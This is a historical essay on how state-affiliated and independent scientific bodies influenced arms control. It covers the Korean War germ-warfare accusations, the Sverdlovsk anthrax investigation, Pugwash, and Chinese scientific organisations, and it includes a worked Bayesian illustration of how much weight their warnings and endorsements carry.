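In January 1998 the Japanese newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* published excerpts from twelve Soviet documents. One is part of a telegram from Mao Zedong to Stalin in February 1952, and the other eleven date from April to June 1953, just after Stalin's death. Weathersby translated them all in *Deceiving the Deceivers*. In three of them, Soviet officials who had served in North Korea describe how the North Koreans, with help from Soviet advisers, prepared false sites of infection for foreign visitors. One says that the advisers also set off explosions near the commission's lodgings to frighten its members into leaving. On 2 May 1953 the Soviet government approved a message telling Mao that the accusations had been "fictitious" and recommending that he drop them. The Soviet ambassador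 delivered it on the night of 11 May, and the campaign stopped that spring.

Someone copied the documents by hand in a closed archive, so the copies carry no stamps or signatures. The officials gave their statements to Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, who was using the affair to destroy a rival. Weathersby concedes that the secret police had a long record of extracting false testimony. She believes these statements because the Soviet leaders acted on them, ordering their UN delegation to let the subject drop and sending a humiliating message to their most important ally. But she rejects the leaders' claim that they had been deceived, since Stalin had approved parts of the campaign.

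Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2010 a Russian archive published the full text of Mao's telegram, and in 2016 Leitenberg added two records confirming that the Soviet leadership discussed the matter in April 1953. In another published telegram, sent on 24 June 1952, the day after the commission first met, Mao told Stalin that its Soviet member, Nikolai Zhukov-Verezhnikov, had looked through the Chinese exhibits and wanted four more Soviet specialists. Mao asked for them to come by air to help prepare the commission's report. Leitenberg notes that Zhukov-Verezhnikov was the commission's only bacteriologist.

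Wu Zhili, who directed the health service of the Chinese forces in Korea, gave a similar account in a memoir that a Chinese journal published in 2013, five years after his death. He wrote that his staff had found no germ-warfare casualties in all of 1952, and that the affair was a "false alarm". When he reported his doubts, his commander, Peng Dehuai, accused him of speaking for the enemy. Wu kept his job and later helped to receive the commission. One lieutenant at first refused to lie to its members about where he had found some fleas, but his superiors persuaded him.

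#### Who still disputes it

China and North Korea have never withdrawn the accusation. In 2008 the Chinese military historian Qu Aiguo dismissed the Soviet documents as untrustworthy copies from a power struggle. But he concluded only that one "cannot deny" American use, which Leitenberg considers a retreat from the flat assertions of earlier Chinese histories.

Stephen Endicott and Edward Hagerman are the best-known Western defenders of the charge. Their 1998 book showed that the United States was developing biological weapons during the war and that China had mounted an enormous public health campaign. Buchanan calls their circumstantial evidence compelling, but they admitted that American archives contained no direct evidence of use. In *Comment on Milton Leitenberg's article*, they also argue that Leitenberg softened his first conclusions and now accepts that the Soviet documents leave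 some questions open. *On the Biological Warfare “Hoax” Thesis* challenges the documents' origin. A reply on the website Age of Transformation questions whether Wu's memoir is genuine.

The evidence of fabrication is much stronger. Leitenberg points out that the only biological weapon the United States had produced by the end of the war was a disease of wheat, which nobody accused it of using. Accounts from Soviet leaders and a senior Chinese army doctor, along with a published telegram from Mao, are also all consistent with fabrication. It is still unclear who had the idea. Chinese commanders may have begun with a mistake, or someone may have planned the campaign from the start. Chinese archives that might settle this remain closed.

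Nobody outside the communist governments had these papers in 1952, but there were already many reasons for doubt. The accusers had turned away the Red Cross and picked an organisation on their own side. The hosts supplied every specimen and witness. Some of the claims could also be checked in a library. Biologists in Britain, the United States and Australia objected that the report paired insects with diseases they do not carry, and described insects arriving in cold that would have killed them.

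Western governments also gave people reasons for suspicion. American officials had granted immunity to the Japanese scientists who ran the wartime programme in return for their data, and General MacArthur's command falsely denied knowing about it. The British government quietly recruited academics, journalists and politicians to attack the commission's report. Their criticisms may have been correct, but readers who learned of the recruitment would have had reason to check them too.

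In Boswell's terms, the accusers' use of the commission was substantiating. They needed authority behind a verdict they had announced in February, before any foreign scientist arrived.

### An academy vice-president and a forbidden programme

People who worked in the secret Soviet biological weapons programme later gave Yuri Ovchinnikov much of the credit for its growth after the 1972 ban. He was a biochemist who became a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1974, before he was forty. By their account, he told military and party leaders in the early 1970s that the new genetics would have military uses and that the country was falling behind the West. The government then created Biopreparat, nominally a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. Much of its work was weapons research, and it also paid for research at some of the Academy's institutes.

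This was major influence, and it meets several steps of the test for treaties, because a scientist brought the leadership a new idea and policy changed. Ovchinnikov may have cared more about his subject than about weapons. The state had suppressed genetics for decades under the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, and military money was the quickest way to rebuild it. The case against him still rests mainly on recollection, and Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, was junior when the programme began. The armed forces had run a weapons programme long before Ovchinnikov and would probably have continued one without him, though perhaps with less modern biology.

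The Academy as a whole did not vote for any of this, and most of its members probably knew nothing about it. Its reputation was still useful. Ovchinnikov published real research and received foreign colleagues, and Soviet biologists attended meetings such as Asilomar, so the Academy looked like a normal part of international science.

Visitors had little chance of detecting the deception, because what they saw was genuine. The better clues were that some institutes never received foreigners and that no inspector could ask why. A Soviet biologist who suspected a breach had nobody safe to tell, and after the state exiled Sakharov in 1980, every other member of the Academy could see what might happen if they spoke out. None of this proved a violation, but it meant that a Soviet academician's assurance of compliance could not count for much, whether or not he believed it.

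### Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city east of the Urals that foreigners could not freely visit. The city had a military microbiology facility called Compound 19. Early in 1980, after émigré newspapers reported an accident there, the Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a release of anthrax from the compound. If they were right, the Soviet Union had probably broken the Biological Weapons Convention four years after it came into force.

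Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, recount that the CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He doubted the agencies' theory, partly because their information was mostly second-hand. He also had a recent reason to distrust them. The Reagan administration was accusing Soviet allies of attacking villagers in South-East Asia with a toxin called "yellow rain", and Meselson helped to show that the samples were bee droppings.

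Meselson asked repeatedly to visit the city. In 1986 Soviet officials invited him to Moscow instead, to talk to four physicians who had dealt with the outbreak. In April 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States and spoke at meetings in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin. All 64 deaths were among the intestinal cases, which suggested that food was the source. Meselson called this explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

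#### Tracing the deaths

The account was discredited as the Soviet Union collapsed. From 1990, Russian newspapers printed interviews with Sverdlovsk doctors who questioned it. In May 1992, a newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's party chief in 1979, as saying that the KGB had admitted a military cause. That June, Meselson finally reached the city with a team of American and Russian researchers.

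*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team worked without the hospital records, which the KGB had confiscated. They compared a list of 68 people whose families were due compensation with gravestones, surviving hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin led interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their families, to learn where each patient had been before falling ill. Meselson recalls in an interview with Brickley, *Matthew Meselson*, that the team had no idea how people would react, but nobody kicked them out and everybody gave them tea and cake.

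The researchers identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. They knew where 66 of the 77 had lived and worked, and mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Sixty of these daytime locations fell in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Sheep and cows had died of anthrax in six villages further out along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

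Some apparent exceptions helped date the release to Monday 2 April. Nine patients had lived and worked outside the affected part of the city, but five of them had attended classes for military reservists at a base next to Compound 19. The classes began on 2 April, and the first patients fell ill on 4 April. Airport weather records showed a wind blowing along the strip for most of 2 April. Fewer than 2% of readings during the rest of the month showed such a wind.

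That match would be an unlikely coincidence if meat had caused the outbreak. If, for example, the wind blew in this direction on one day in fifty, the chance of at least one such day between 2 and 4 April would be about 6% (1 − 0.98³). An infection carried by the wind would have required such a day, so the match is about seventeen times as likely on that explanation. Contaminated meat should also have made people ill wherever families had bought and eaten it, instead of mainly along one straight line. The autopsies settled the other main question by showing that the victims had breathed the bacteria in.

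Meselson and colleagues concluded that the outbreak came from an airborne release at the compound on 2 April. The intelligence agencies had been right about the source, but because deaths continued for weeks, they had wrongly assumed that people later ate meat from infected cattle. Meselson's team found that one day's exposure could explain all the cases, since some victims fell ill only after several weeks. Early press reports of a thousand deaths were also far too high.

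The study could not determine what the compound had been doing. Meselson thought the release was small enough to have come from defensive research, which the convention allows. American weapons specialists thought the release was much larger, and Alibek said the compound was producing anthrax on an industrial scale. Wampler and Blanton report that, according to people from the Soviet programme, workers had failed to replace a filter in the production plant. The Russian military continued to deny responsibility, and in 1998 a general from its biological defence directorate told an interviewer that professionals laughed at the story.

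#### What the 1988 audience could see

Meselson's mistake is more instructive than a Soviet sympathiser's would be, because he was independent of both governments and had just shown that one of them was wrong. He may have been slow to accept that a treaty he had worked for had been broken. The doctors he heard were real specialists, and anthrax did occur naturally among livestock in the region. Members of his later team who attended the 1988 meetings recalled thinking the case was plausible but needed more evidence.

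The gaps in the evidence were a warning sign. The Soviet government had chosen the physicians, and it showed its guests selected autopsy material instead of the full hospital records. No outsider could visit the city or speak to a victim's family. Nobody had yet heard from the local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, who had kept their notes and tissue samples from the KGB and did not publish their findings until 1993. Meselson did recognise that the question remained open, and he kept asking for access even after he found the official story convincing.

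Olga Yampolskaya, who had treated patients in the intensive care unit in 1979, took part in both inquiries. She was among the four physicians who met Meselson in Moscow in 1986. In 1994, when Russian doctors could speak freely and researchers could visit the families, she co-authored the study that traced the deaths to Compound 19.

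## What state-affiliated and independent bodies can each deliver

The Soviet scientists who depended most on the state were often the only ones who could bring a treaty proposal to its leaders. So although the two anthrax inquiries seem to support dealing with independent scientists and avoiding those who answer to the state, that rule works poorly for foreigners seeking a treaty.

### Evangelista's argument about strong states

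Matthew Evangelista described this trade-off in *The paradox of state strength* (1995). He developed the theory with Thomas Risse-Kappen, whose study of common security had made a similar point about access and allies. In a centralised state, such as the Soviet Union before 1989, few scientists get a hearing, but once a leader is persuaded, ministers and generals carry out the decision. In an open state, such as the United States, most scientists find someone who listens, but that person needs many others to agree, and opponents can lobby the same people. Price (2003), in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, quotes Evangelista's later summary that fragmented states "have difficulty implementing the new policies".

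Suppose scientists put 100 proposals to each kind of government. In the centralised state, the leaders hear five and carry out four. In the open state, politicians and officials hear sixty and carry out six. The open state carries out more proposals overall, but only 10% of those that are heard, compared with 80% in the centralised state.

The example also shows how Evangelista's finding can be compatible with one that seems to contradict it. *Nonprofit Environmental Organizations in World Politics* (1995) argues that environmental groups working across borders are more likely to reach their goals in countries where society dominates the state, because those countries offer more points of access. That may be true of campaigners with many aims and no special contacts. Scientists who want one treaty and know a colleague with access to the leader have more reason to care about what happens after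 the leader hears them.

Evangelista's case is a demanding one because earlier theorists expected unofficial foreign contacts to matter least in secretive, authoritarian states, and least of all in military policy, according to his companion chapter, *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia* (1995).

### Testing and missile defence before and after 1989

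His evidence comes from two Soviet policies, which he follows through the years around 1989, when the Communist Party began to lose its monopoly on power.

On nuclear testing, the scientists and doctors who wanted a halt had unusually good access to Soviet leaders. At a June 1984 congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, the American cardiologist Bernard Lown called for a unilateral initiative. His co-president, Evgenii Chazov, treated the Soviet leaders. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985. In July 1986 he met a forum of scientists who opposed testing, and the next month he extended the halt. Evangelista thinks the Chernobyl reactor accident that April probably influenced him too.

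American policy on the 1986 seismic project was much less coherent. Most senior officials were unenthusiastic, but this made little difference because junior officials handled the applications under standing rules. Export licences for sensitive equipment went through fairly smoothly, but routine visas for Soviet scientists ran into trouble, and American testing continued.

The other policy was missile defence. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for defences based partly in space. Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, leading members of a new committee of Soviet scientists, argued that the Soviet Union could defeat such a system with cheap countermeasures and had no need to copy it. Sagdeev later became an informal adviser to the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and reported to him directly. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev and the diplomat Georgii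 Kornienko insisted that Moscow should not cut its long-range missiles unless the United States gave up missile defences. According to Akhromeev, Shevardnadze was prepared to separate the two issues as early as December 1987. The Soviet government did so in September 1989.

Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, had a simpler explanation for the new Soviet openness to inspection. He thought Moscow had decided it would learn more from inspections than Washington would. Evangelista replies that the Soviet government opened a disputed radar station and its laser laboratories without asking to see anything in return.

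From 1989 scientists could campaign more freely, but so could everyone else. Military officers in the new Soviet parliament argued for more tests, and American supporters of missile defence found allies among Russian weapons designers. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin proposed a joint global defence system, and the next month he ordered preparations to resume testing in the Arctic. Shevardnadze wrote that people carry out directives only if they are tied to those in command by shared interests, or by obedience and fear.

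The testing case fits the theory less well after 1989 than before. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, and although Yeltsin made preparations for more, none took place. Testing therefore ended just when well-placed scientists had supposedly lost their influence. A mass movement in Kazakhstan, led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov, deserves much of the credit, and the republic closed its test site in August 1991. The more open system weakened a few scientists with access to the leadership, but it also let ordinary people press for the same policy.

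### One country and an unusual leader

The comparison rests on one country, and Gorbachev was an unusual leader who sought out scientists and was willing to overrule his generals. After 1989 he was losing control of the economy and the country, so his weaker control over policy may have had little to do with how open the system had become.

American policy also suggests that individual leaders matter. In July 1993 President Clinton extended the halt to American nuclear testing, reversing the policy of Reagan and Bush. Evangelista gives much of the credit to Frank von Hippel and to Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the NRDC, the American group behind the seismic project. US institutions were no more centralised than before, but the president was more receptive.

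Evangelista's 1999 book answers part of the objection by covering earlier leaders. *Unarmed Forces*, a review in Physics Today, describes the book's long sections on Khrushchev's test-ban policy and on how Brezhnev's government came to accept the ABM Treaty. But there is little evidence that scientists persuaded Brezhnev. Spencer's notes of a March 1994 conversation, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, record Evangelista saying that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope.

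Evangelista's argument has the same gap as Risse-Kappen's, because a state's structure is a poor guide to whether its leader will listen. But it does predict that if a state becomes more centralised while its leaders remain just as receptive, outsiders should find it harder to get a hearing but achieve more when they do. This could be tested in other countries. Ovchinnikov's success in promoting biological weapons showed that strong states carry out bad advice as readily as good advice.

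### How Soviet delegates kept the trust of both sides

Access to Soviet leaders came with conditions, which Lüscher (2020) reconstructs from the records of the Soviet Pugwash committee. Aleksandr Topchiev usually led the early delegations. He was a chemist and vice-president of the Academy who had joined the party in 1932 and served as a deputy minister. For the first conference, in 1957, the party leadership approved Topchiev, two other scientists and Vladimir Pavlichenko, who went as a translator and monitored the meeting for the KGB.

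Delegates also had little financial independence. Issues in Science and Technology's *Science in the New Russia* explains that the central government funded the Academy through block grants, which passed down through its institutes. Researchers could not apply for individual grants, so a scientist who lost official favour had no other source of funding.

The Academy's presidium gave each delegation written instructions that followed party policy. For the second conference, in 1958, it issued twelve pages telling delegates to use the launch of Sputnik as an argument for disarmament, press for an end to nuclear tests, and maintain that civilian nuclear plants were harmless. Later that year, it told delegates to condemn American and British actions in the Middle East. In 1959, delegates had to dismiss Western doubts about whether underground explosions could be detected.

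After conferences, Soviet delegates wrote reports in what Lüscher calls "speaking bolshevik", historian Stephen Kotkin's term for showing loyalty through the party's vocabulary. The public statement from the 1960 Moscow conference described the discussions as cordial and constructive, but the Soviet delegation's internal report described American accusations from the start and called Paul Doty, later the American leader of the disarmament study group, a repeated troublemaker. Neither document is a neutral record, because the public statement had to protect future meetings and the internal report had to show the party that its delegates had defended Soviet policy.

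Topchiev was skilful at satisfying both the Soviet leadership and his Western colleagues. In September 1959 the physicist Leo Szilárd sent him a paper to pass to Khrushchev. It defended mutual deterrence, which contradicted the Soviet demand for complete disarmament. Topchiev gave the paper to the Central Committee with a note that showed his loyalty by accusing Szilárd of drawing up a "cynical price list of cities". But he also advised against publishing it, because a Soviet newspaper would have to attack it, which would damage relations with a useful colleague. The leadership thus received an unwelcome American argument, and Szilárd escaped public denunciation.

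Western scientists knew that their Soviet colleagues were not free. At the third conference, Topchiev read out a telegram from Khrushchev, and some listeners took it as proof that the Soviet delegates merely repeated their government's position. Topchiev reported that his group had persuaded these listeners that the telegram showed the scientists' influence on the government. He had an obvious reason to say so, but he could sometimes win official approval for a proposal. In 1958 Szilárd suggested small, unofficial talks between Soviet and American scientists. Topchiev and two heads of the Soviet atomic programme took the idea to Khrushchev in June, and the party leadership approved it the same month. The talks finally took place after the 1960 conference in Moscow.

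Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, explain that Western organisers, careful about appearances, were wary of the word "peace" because many people associated it with Soviet propaganda. The organisers also tried to invite Western scientists from both left and right, including some with government connections. Kraft and colleagues describe Pugwash as a set of national groups coordinated by an international committee. A government could therefore control its own delegation without controlling the whole conference.

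Few records of informal talks exist, so it is mostly unknown how freely delegates spoke over dinner or on a walk. Some scientists were not there. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a paper presented in July 2026, examines letters that Andrei Sakharov wrote to the conferences in 1975 and 1982, criticising Soviet science diplomacy. The 1982 letter never reached the anniversary meeting he wrote it for.

### What a warning or an endorsement reveals

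A government listening to foreign scientists may want to know whether a danger is real and whether the other government would accept a particular treaty clause. State-affiliated and independent bodies are useful for different questions. Suppose the government starts with a 30% probability, or odds of 3 to 7, that the answer to each is yes. This figure and the other percentages in the table are invented.

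| What the listener hears | How often the body says this if the answer is yes | How often it says this if the answer is no | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent body warns that the danger is real | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| A state-affiliated body warns that the danger is real | 90% | 75% | 34% |
| An independent body backs the clause | 60% | 50% | 34% |
| A state-affiliated body backs the clause | 80% | 10% | 77% |

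By Bayes' rule, the independent body's warning multiplies the odds by 4 (80/20), raising them to 12 to 7, a probability of about 63%. The state-affiliated body warns more often when the danger is real, but it also usually warns when there is none, perhaps because its government finds the warning convenient. Its warning therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.2, which barely changes the probability.

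A warning can be correct and still give the listener little information. In 1958 the Soviet delegates had instructions to stress the radiation danger from weapons tests and to call civilian nuclear plants harmless. The danger from tests was real, but the delegates would have stressed it even if it weren't.

A state-affiliated body's warning carries more weight when it contradicts its government. Suppose there is a 30% probability that a danger the government denies is real, and that the body would warn of it in 20% of cases where such a danger is real and 1% of cases where it isn't. A warning then raises the probability to about 90%. Silence lowers it only to about 26%, because the body would usually keep quiet either way.

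On the treaty clause, dependence on the government becomes an advantage, because scientists who need permission to speak will seldom back a clause their leaders have already ruled out. Their backing therefore multiplies the odds by 8, to 24:7. A government may still use scientists to test an offer and then disown it. Independent scientists usually judge a clause on its merits, so the listener may learn little from them about their government's intentions.

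State-affiliated and independent bodies are most useful together. Suppose an agreement is worth pursuing only if the danger is real and the other government will accept the clause, and that these two conditions are unrelated. The chance that both are true starts at 9%. It rises to about 49% after a warning from an independent body and an endorsement from a state-affiliated one. It rises to only 26% if the state-affiliated body supplies both the warning and the endorsement, and to 21% if the independent body does.

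For a real body, a listener can only estimate these percentages roughly from its record, by checking how often it has contradicted its government and how often the government later adopted what it had backed.

### The limits of independence

Independent scientists also depend on money and on people who can influence what they say. In September 1960 an American news agency quoted Pugwash's patron, Cyrus Eaton, announcing that "his" next conference would take place in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Sachse calls this the last straw for the scientists. Zaidi, in *The Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*, defends Eaton as genuinely committed to international peace. But even a sincere patron could make the scientists look as though they worked for him. Price notes that governments and companies finance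 some advocacy groups, and that experts often lose influence when people doubt their objectivity.

Governments can also control who takes part. According to the National Academies, the United States often withheld approval for technology exchanges with the Soviet Union to win concessions on cultural exchanges. The Federation of American Scientists complained that until mid-December 1991 the Department of Energy had tried to keep experts from its national laboratories out of joint workshops with Soviet scientists. The department's reason was that the subjects were not on the Bush administration's approved arms control agenda. The department let two weapons scientists join a delegation to Ukraine as the Soviet Union collapsed.

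Scientists face a harder choice over whether to hold a security clearance. A clearance lets them see secret evidence, but they cannot reveal it, and the government can take the clearance away, as it did with Robert Oppenheimer in 1954 after he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Without one, they can speak freely, but officials can always reply that the scientists do not know the secret facts.

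Sanctions law can limit how a professional association serves its foreign members, even when the association has no dispute with them. In 2002 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an international association based in the United States, cut services to members in Iran and several other countries under American sanctions. It also stopped editing papers from those countries. The US Treasury at first said such editing required a licence, then decided in April 2004 that it did not. Sanctions have since caused a dispute at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference.

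Patriotism can influence scientists even when no government instructs them. In May 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, Topchiev wrote to Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, protesting the flight of a "military reconnaissance plane". Rabinowitch replied that he and his colleagues were unhappy about the setback caused by the loss of an "observation plane". He was a committed supporter of Pugwash, and there is no sign that anyone told him which words to use. National experience can also shape scientists' views. The review forum by Evangelista and colleagues describes how Japanese participants in the 1960s shared their public's wish to abolish nuclear weapons, while the American and Soviet delegates took deterrence as their starting point.

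Such loyalties make an independent body less informative about a rival country than about its own. Suppose patriotism leads the independent body in the table to warn of a rival's weapons in 40% of cases where there is no danger, instead of 20%. Its warning then raises the probability of danger from 30% to only 46%.

### Which pairings worked

The most productive arrangement paired a state-affiliated body from the centralised country with a more independent one from the open country. In the 1986 seismic project, the Soviet Academy could get foreign instruments into the country, and the NRDC could vouch for the results in Congress. The talks before the ABM Treaty followed a similar pattern, though with less certain results.

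In both cases the Americans had ties to people in power at home. A group with no such ties might have judged the evidence just as well but would have had more trouble getting anyone in Washington to act on it.

Two teams of government-appointed experts can also do good work if their governments want an agreement, or at least don't interfere. The Group of Scientific Experts worked under these conditions, but the seismologists who met in Geneva in 1959 did not.

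Pairing two independent groups worked for recombinant DNA because the scientists who made the promises were doing the experiments themselves. It is much less promising for weapons that governments own. Sakharov, for example, was the most independent voice in Soviet physics, but by the time he wrote to Pugwash he could not commit his government to anything.

The historical evidence is clearest against relying on a state-affiliated body to certify that its own government is obeying a treaty. Independent foreigners do not solve this problem if the hosts choose all the evidence, as they did for the Needham commission and for the American audiences of the Soviet doctors who spoke about anthrax. In Kazakhstan, by contrast, American seismologists brought their own instruments.

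## Chinese scientific organisations in international rule-making

Evangelista's argument about access and follow-through rests on one centralised state, the Soviet Union, and China offers a second case. One of its leading physicists attended the first Pugwash conference, but Chinese scientists later stayed away for a quarter of a century. By the 1990s Chinese weapons scientists were meeting Americans regularly and advising their government on the nuclear test ban. In March 2026 China's scientific societies called a boycott of a leading AI conference over one of its rules, and the conference withdrew the rule four days after publishing it.

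### Who runs CAST and its member societies

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) was formed in 1958 when two earlier federations merged. It brings together more than 200 national societies and a network of local associations. Its constitution defines it as a people's organisation, led by the Communist Party, that links scientists with the Party and government. "People's organisation" is a legal category for a handful of bodies, including the official trade unions. They are exempt from the registration required of ordinary associations, and the state funds much of their work. Abroad, CAST acts as a non-governmental body. It joined the international federation of academies and scientific unions in 1982 and has had consultative status at the United Nations since 2004.

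A national congress elects CAST's governing committee every five years, and the committee chooses a president. But the main decisions are made by a Communist Party group inside the association, which answers to the Party's Central Committee. Wan Gang, elected president in 2016, was also China's science minister at the time, but he did not belong to the Communist Party. The secretary of the Party group ran the secretariat, which handles daily business. Foreign visitors who have persuaded the president may therefore still have to persuade the Party group.

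The member societies have more freedom, but regulations from 1998 require each one to register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs and have an official supervising body. For many scientific societies, that body is CAST. Officials can refuse to register a second society in a field that already has one, so unhappy members cannot easily set up a rival. Since 2018, the ministry has also told societies to write Party-building into their charters.

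The China Computer Federation (CCF), founded in 1962, works under these rules but governs itself more than most. Delegates of its members choose its leaders in contested elections, and it earns much of its income from dues, conferences and sponsors. It depends on the state more for permission to exist than for money. It also publishes a catalogue that ranks the world's computing conferences and journals A, B or C. Many Chinese universities consult the catalogue when they hire and promote, which gives the CCF some power over foreign conferences too.

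The political scientist Jessica Teets called this style of rule "consultative authoritarianism" in 2013. The state allows groups some autonomy because it wants their expertise, but controls them indirectly. Her research concerned local civic groups, but the description fits the CCF well, and CAST less well because the Party runs it from within.

Zhou Peiyuan, a physicist who was CAST's president from 1980 to 1986, led an inspection tour by members of a national advisory body in 1988 and then urged the country's leaders to postpone the Three Gorges dam on the Yangtze. The journalist Dai Qing included an interview with him in a book of arguments against the project, published early in 1989. After the army crushed the Tiananmen protests that June, the government banned the book and jailed Dai. Zhou was in his eighties and too eminent to punish, but he did not stop the dam, which the national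 legislature approved in 1992. Scientists with less protection had good reason to keep such objections private.

### Zhou Peiyuan and the long absence from Pugwash

Zhou Peiyuan was the Chinese participant at the first Pugwash conference, held at Cyrus Eaton's lodge in July 1957. He had taken his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology and later attended Einstein's seminar at Princeton, so he could talk to the Western scientists as a colleague. Gordon Barrett's *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy* (2022) treats such trips as part of a wider effort by the Chinese government, which few Western states recognised, to appeal to foreign opinion through scientists, whose contacts officials supervised. The Needham commission of 1952 had come to China through similar connections.

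Chinese scientists stopped attending Pugwash after the Moscow conference of 1960. China was quarrelling with the Soviet Union and building its own bomb, and its leaders saw little to gain from meetings that might help the existing nuclear powers agree to restrict newcomers. The Chinese government denounced the 1963 test ban as a fraud and exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964. Chinese scientists were therefore absent during the years when their Soviet and American colleagues argued about missile defence.

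Some personal ties survived. In a separate essay, Barrett traces Zhou's friendship with Dorothy Hodgkin, a British crystallographer who often visited China and became president of Pugwash in 1976. Chinese scientists returned to Pugwash in 1985, and its annual conference met in Beijing in 1991.

This network probably did not bring China into arms control, since China had joined the disarmament conference in Geneva in 1980, five years before its scientists returned to Pugwash. The friendships made that return easier once Chinese leaders wanted it, but they do not explain why the leaders changed their minds.

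### Talks between weapons scientists, and the Cox Report

A more specialised exchange began in 1988 between the US National Academy of Sciences' Committee on International Security and Arms Control and the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control. The Academy had set up its committee in 1980, at first to meet Soviet scientists. The Chinese group drew many of its members from nuclear weapons institutes and worked under a peace association with links to the Party's international department. This kind of pairing had worked best in exchanges with the Soviet Union.

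The Chinese members had unusually good connections to their country's leadership. From 1986 to 2006 the presidents of CAST were Qian Xuesen, who had led China's missile programme, then Zhu Guangya and Zhou Guangzhao, who had both worked on its nuclear weapons.

The meetings were private, so their effects are hard to trace. Their clearest public product is an English-Chinese glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms, which the two groups published in 2008. It was useful because a term and its usual translation can have different connotations. The usual Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, also suggests intimidation, which helps explain why Chinese officials long refused to describe their own policy that way. An American who asked about China's "deterrent" could give offence without learning anything. Gronlund thinks personal relationships between Chinese and American scientists, like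 the earlier Soviet-American ones, proved essential to progress on arms control. The glossary is good evidence that the two groups came to understand each other better, but it doesn't show that either government changed a policy.

In the mid-1990s American and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together directly. Scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia discussed with Chinese colleagues how to verify a test ban and how to guard and account for nuclear material. In Beijing in July 1998, they demonstrated a system for guarding and accounting for such material.

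In May 1999 a US House committee led by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing design information on seven American nuclear warheads. The report described scientific exchanges as one of the channels China used to collect secrets. Congress restricted visits to the laboratories from countries it considered sensitive, and the joint work stopped.

The suspicion had some basis. A damage assessment by American intelligence agencies, released a month earlier, concluded that Chinese espionage had obtained classified weapons information. It listed many sources of China's progress, including contacts with foreign scientists, publications, leaks and China's own research, and found that nobody could tell how much each had contributed. Critics of the Cox Report published a detailed rebuttal at Stanford that December, calling the report's language inflammatory and some of its claims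 poorly supported. One critic, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, had chaired the American academy's committee, so he was defending a kind of exchange he had helped to build.

On 7 May, less than three weeks before the Cox Report came out, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Beijing suspended official arms control talks. The laboratories might have lost their Chinese partners for a time even without the report. But the bombing does not explain the new American restrictions, and governments did not resume substantial work on nuclear security until the middle of the next decade.

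The academy's talks with the Chinese group survived, probably because the academy chose its own delegates and was not responsible for secret facilities, while laboratory employees needed permission from the Department of Energy. The less official channel was harder to shut down, but it could also do less, such as compiling a glossary rather than installing equipment in a Chinese nuclear plant.

### Why China signed the test ban

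China conducted its last nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September. It had carried out 45 tests, while the United States had carried out more than 1,000, so the treaty preserved a large American lead in testing experience.

*Learning versus Adaptation*, an article by the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston in *The China Journal*, provides the most useful terms for explaining such a decision. A government adapts when it changes its policy in response to new circumstances but keeps the same aims and view of the world. It learns when it changes its beliefs about what it should want or about what causes what. For example, a government that still sees testing as the way to security may adapt by signing a ban because the consequences of refusing have become too serious. If it signs because its scientists have convinced it that an arms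 race would leave it less safe, it has learned.

Johnston found that China had a growing community of arms control specialists, many with foreign contacts, but that its policy so far looked more like adaptation than learning. His article appeared in January 1996, eight months before China signed the treaty, so it does not cover the events of that summer. In his book *Social States* (2008), he argued that the treaty limited China's ability to modernise its warheads and that neither bribes nor threats from other governments offset this. He argued that China signed mainly out of concern for its standing, because its leaders did not want the country to be seen as blocking a treaty most of the world supported.

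| Explanation | What we should expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | China finishes the tests it needs, then signs | Seven tests between October 1993 and July 1996, then a halt |
| Learning from experts | Chinese officials argue that testing harms China's own security, and testing slows before the deadline | Testing continued until the text was almost complete |
| Concern for standing | China gives way when it would otherwise be isolated | It dropped or softened several demands in the final months |

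The first and third explanations are stronger than the second. They are also compatible, since a government that cares about its reputation will still want to finish its tests first.

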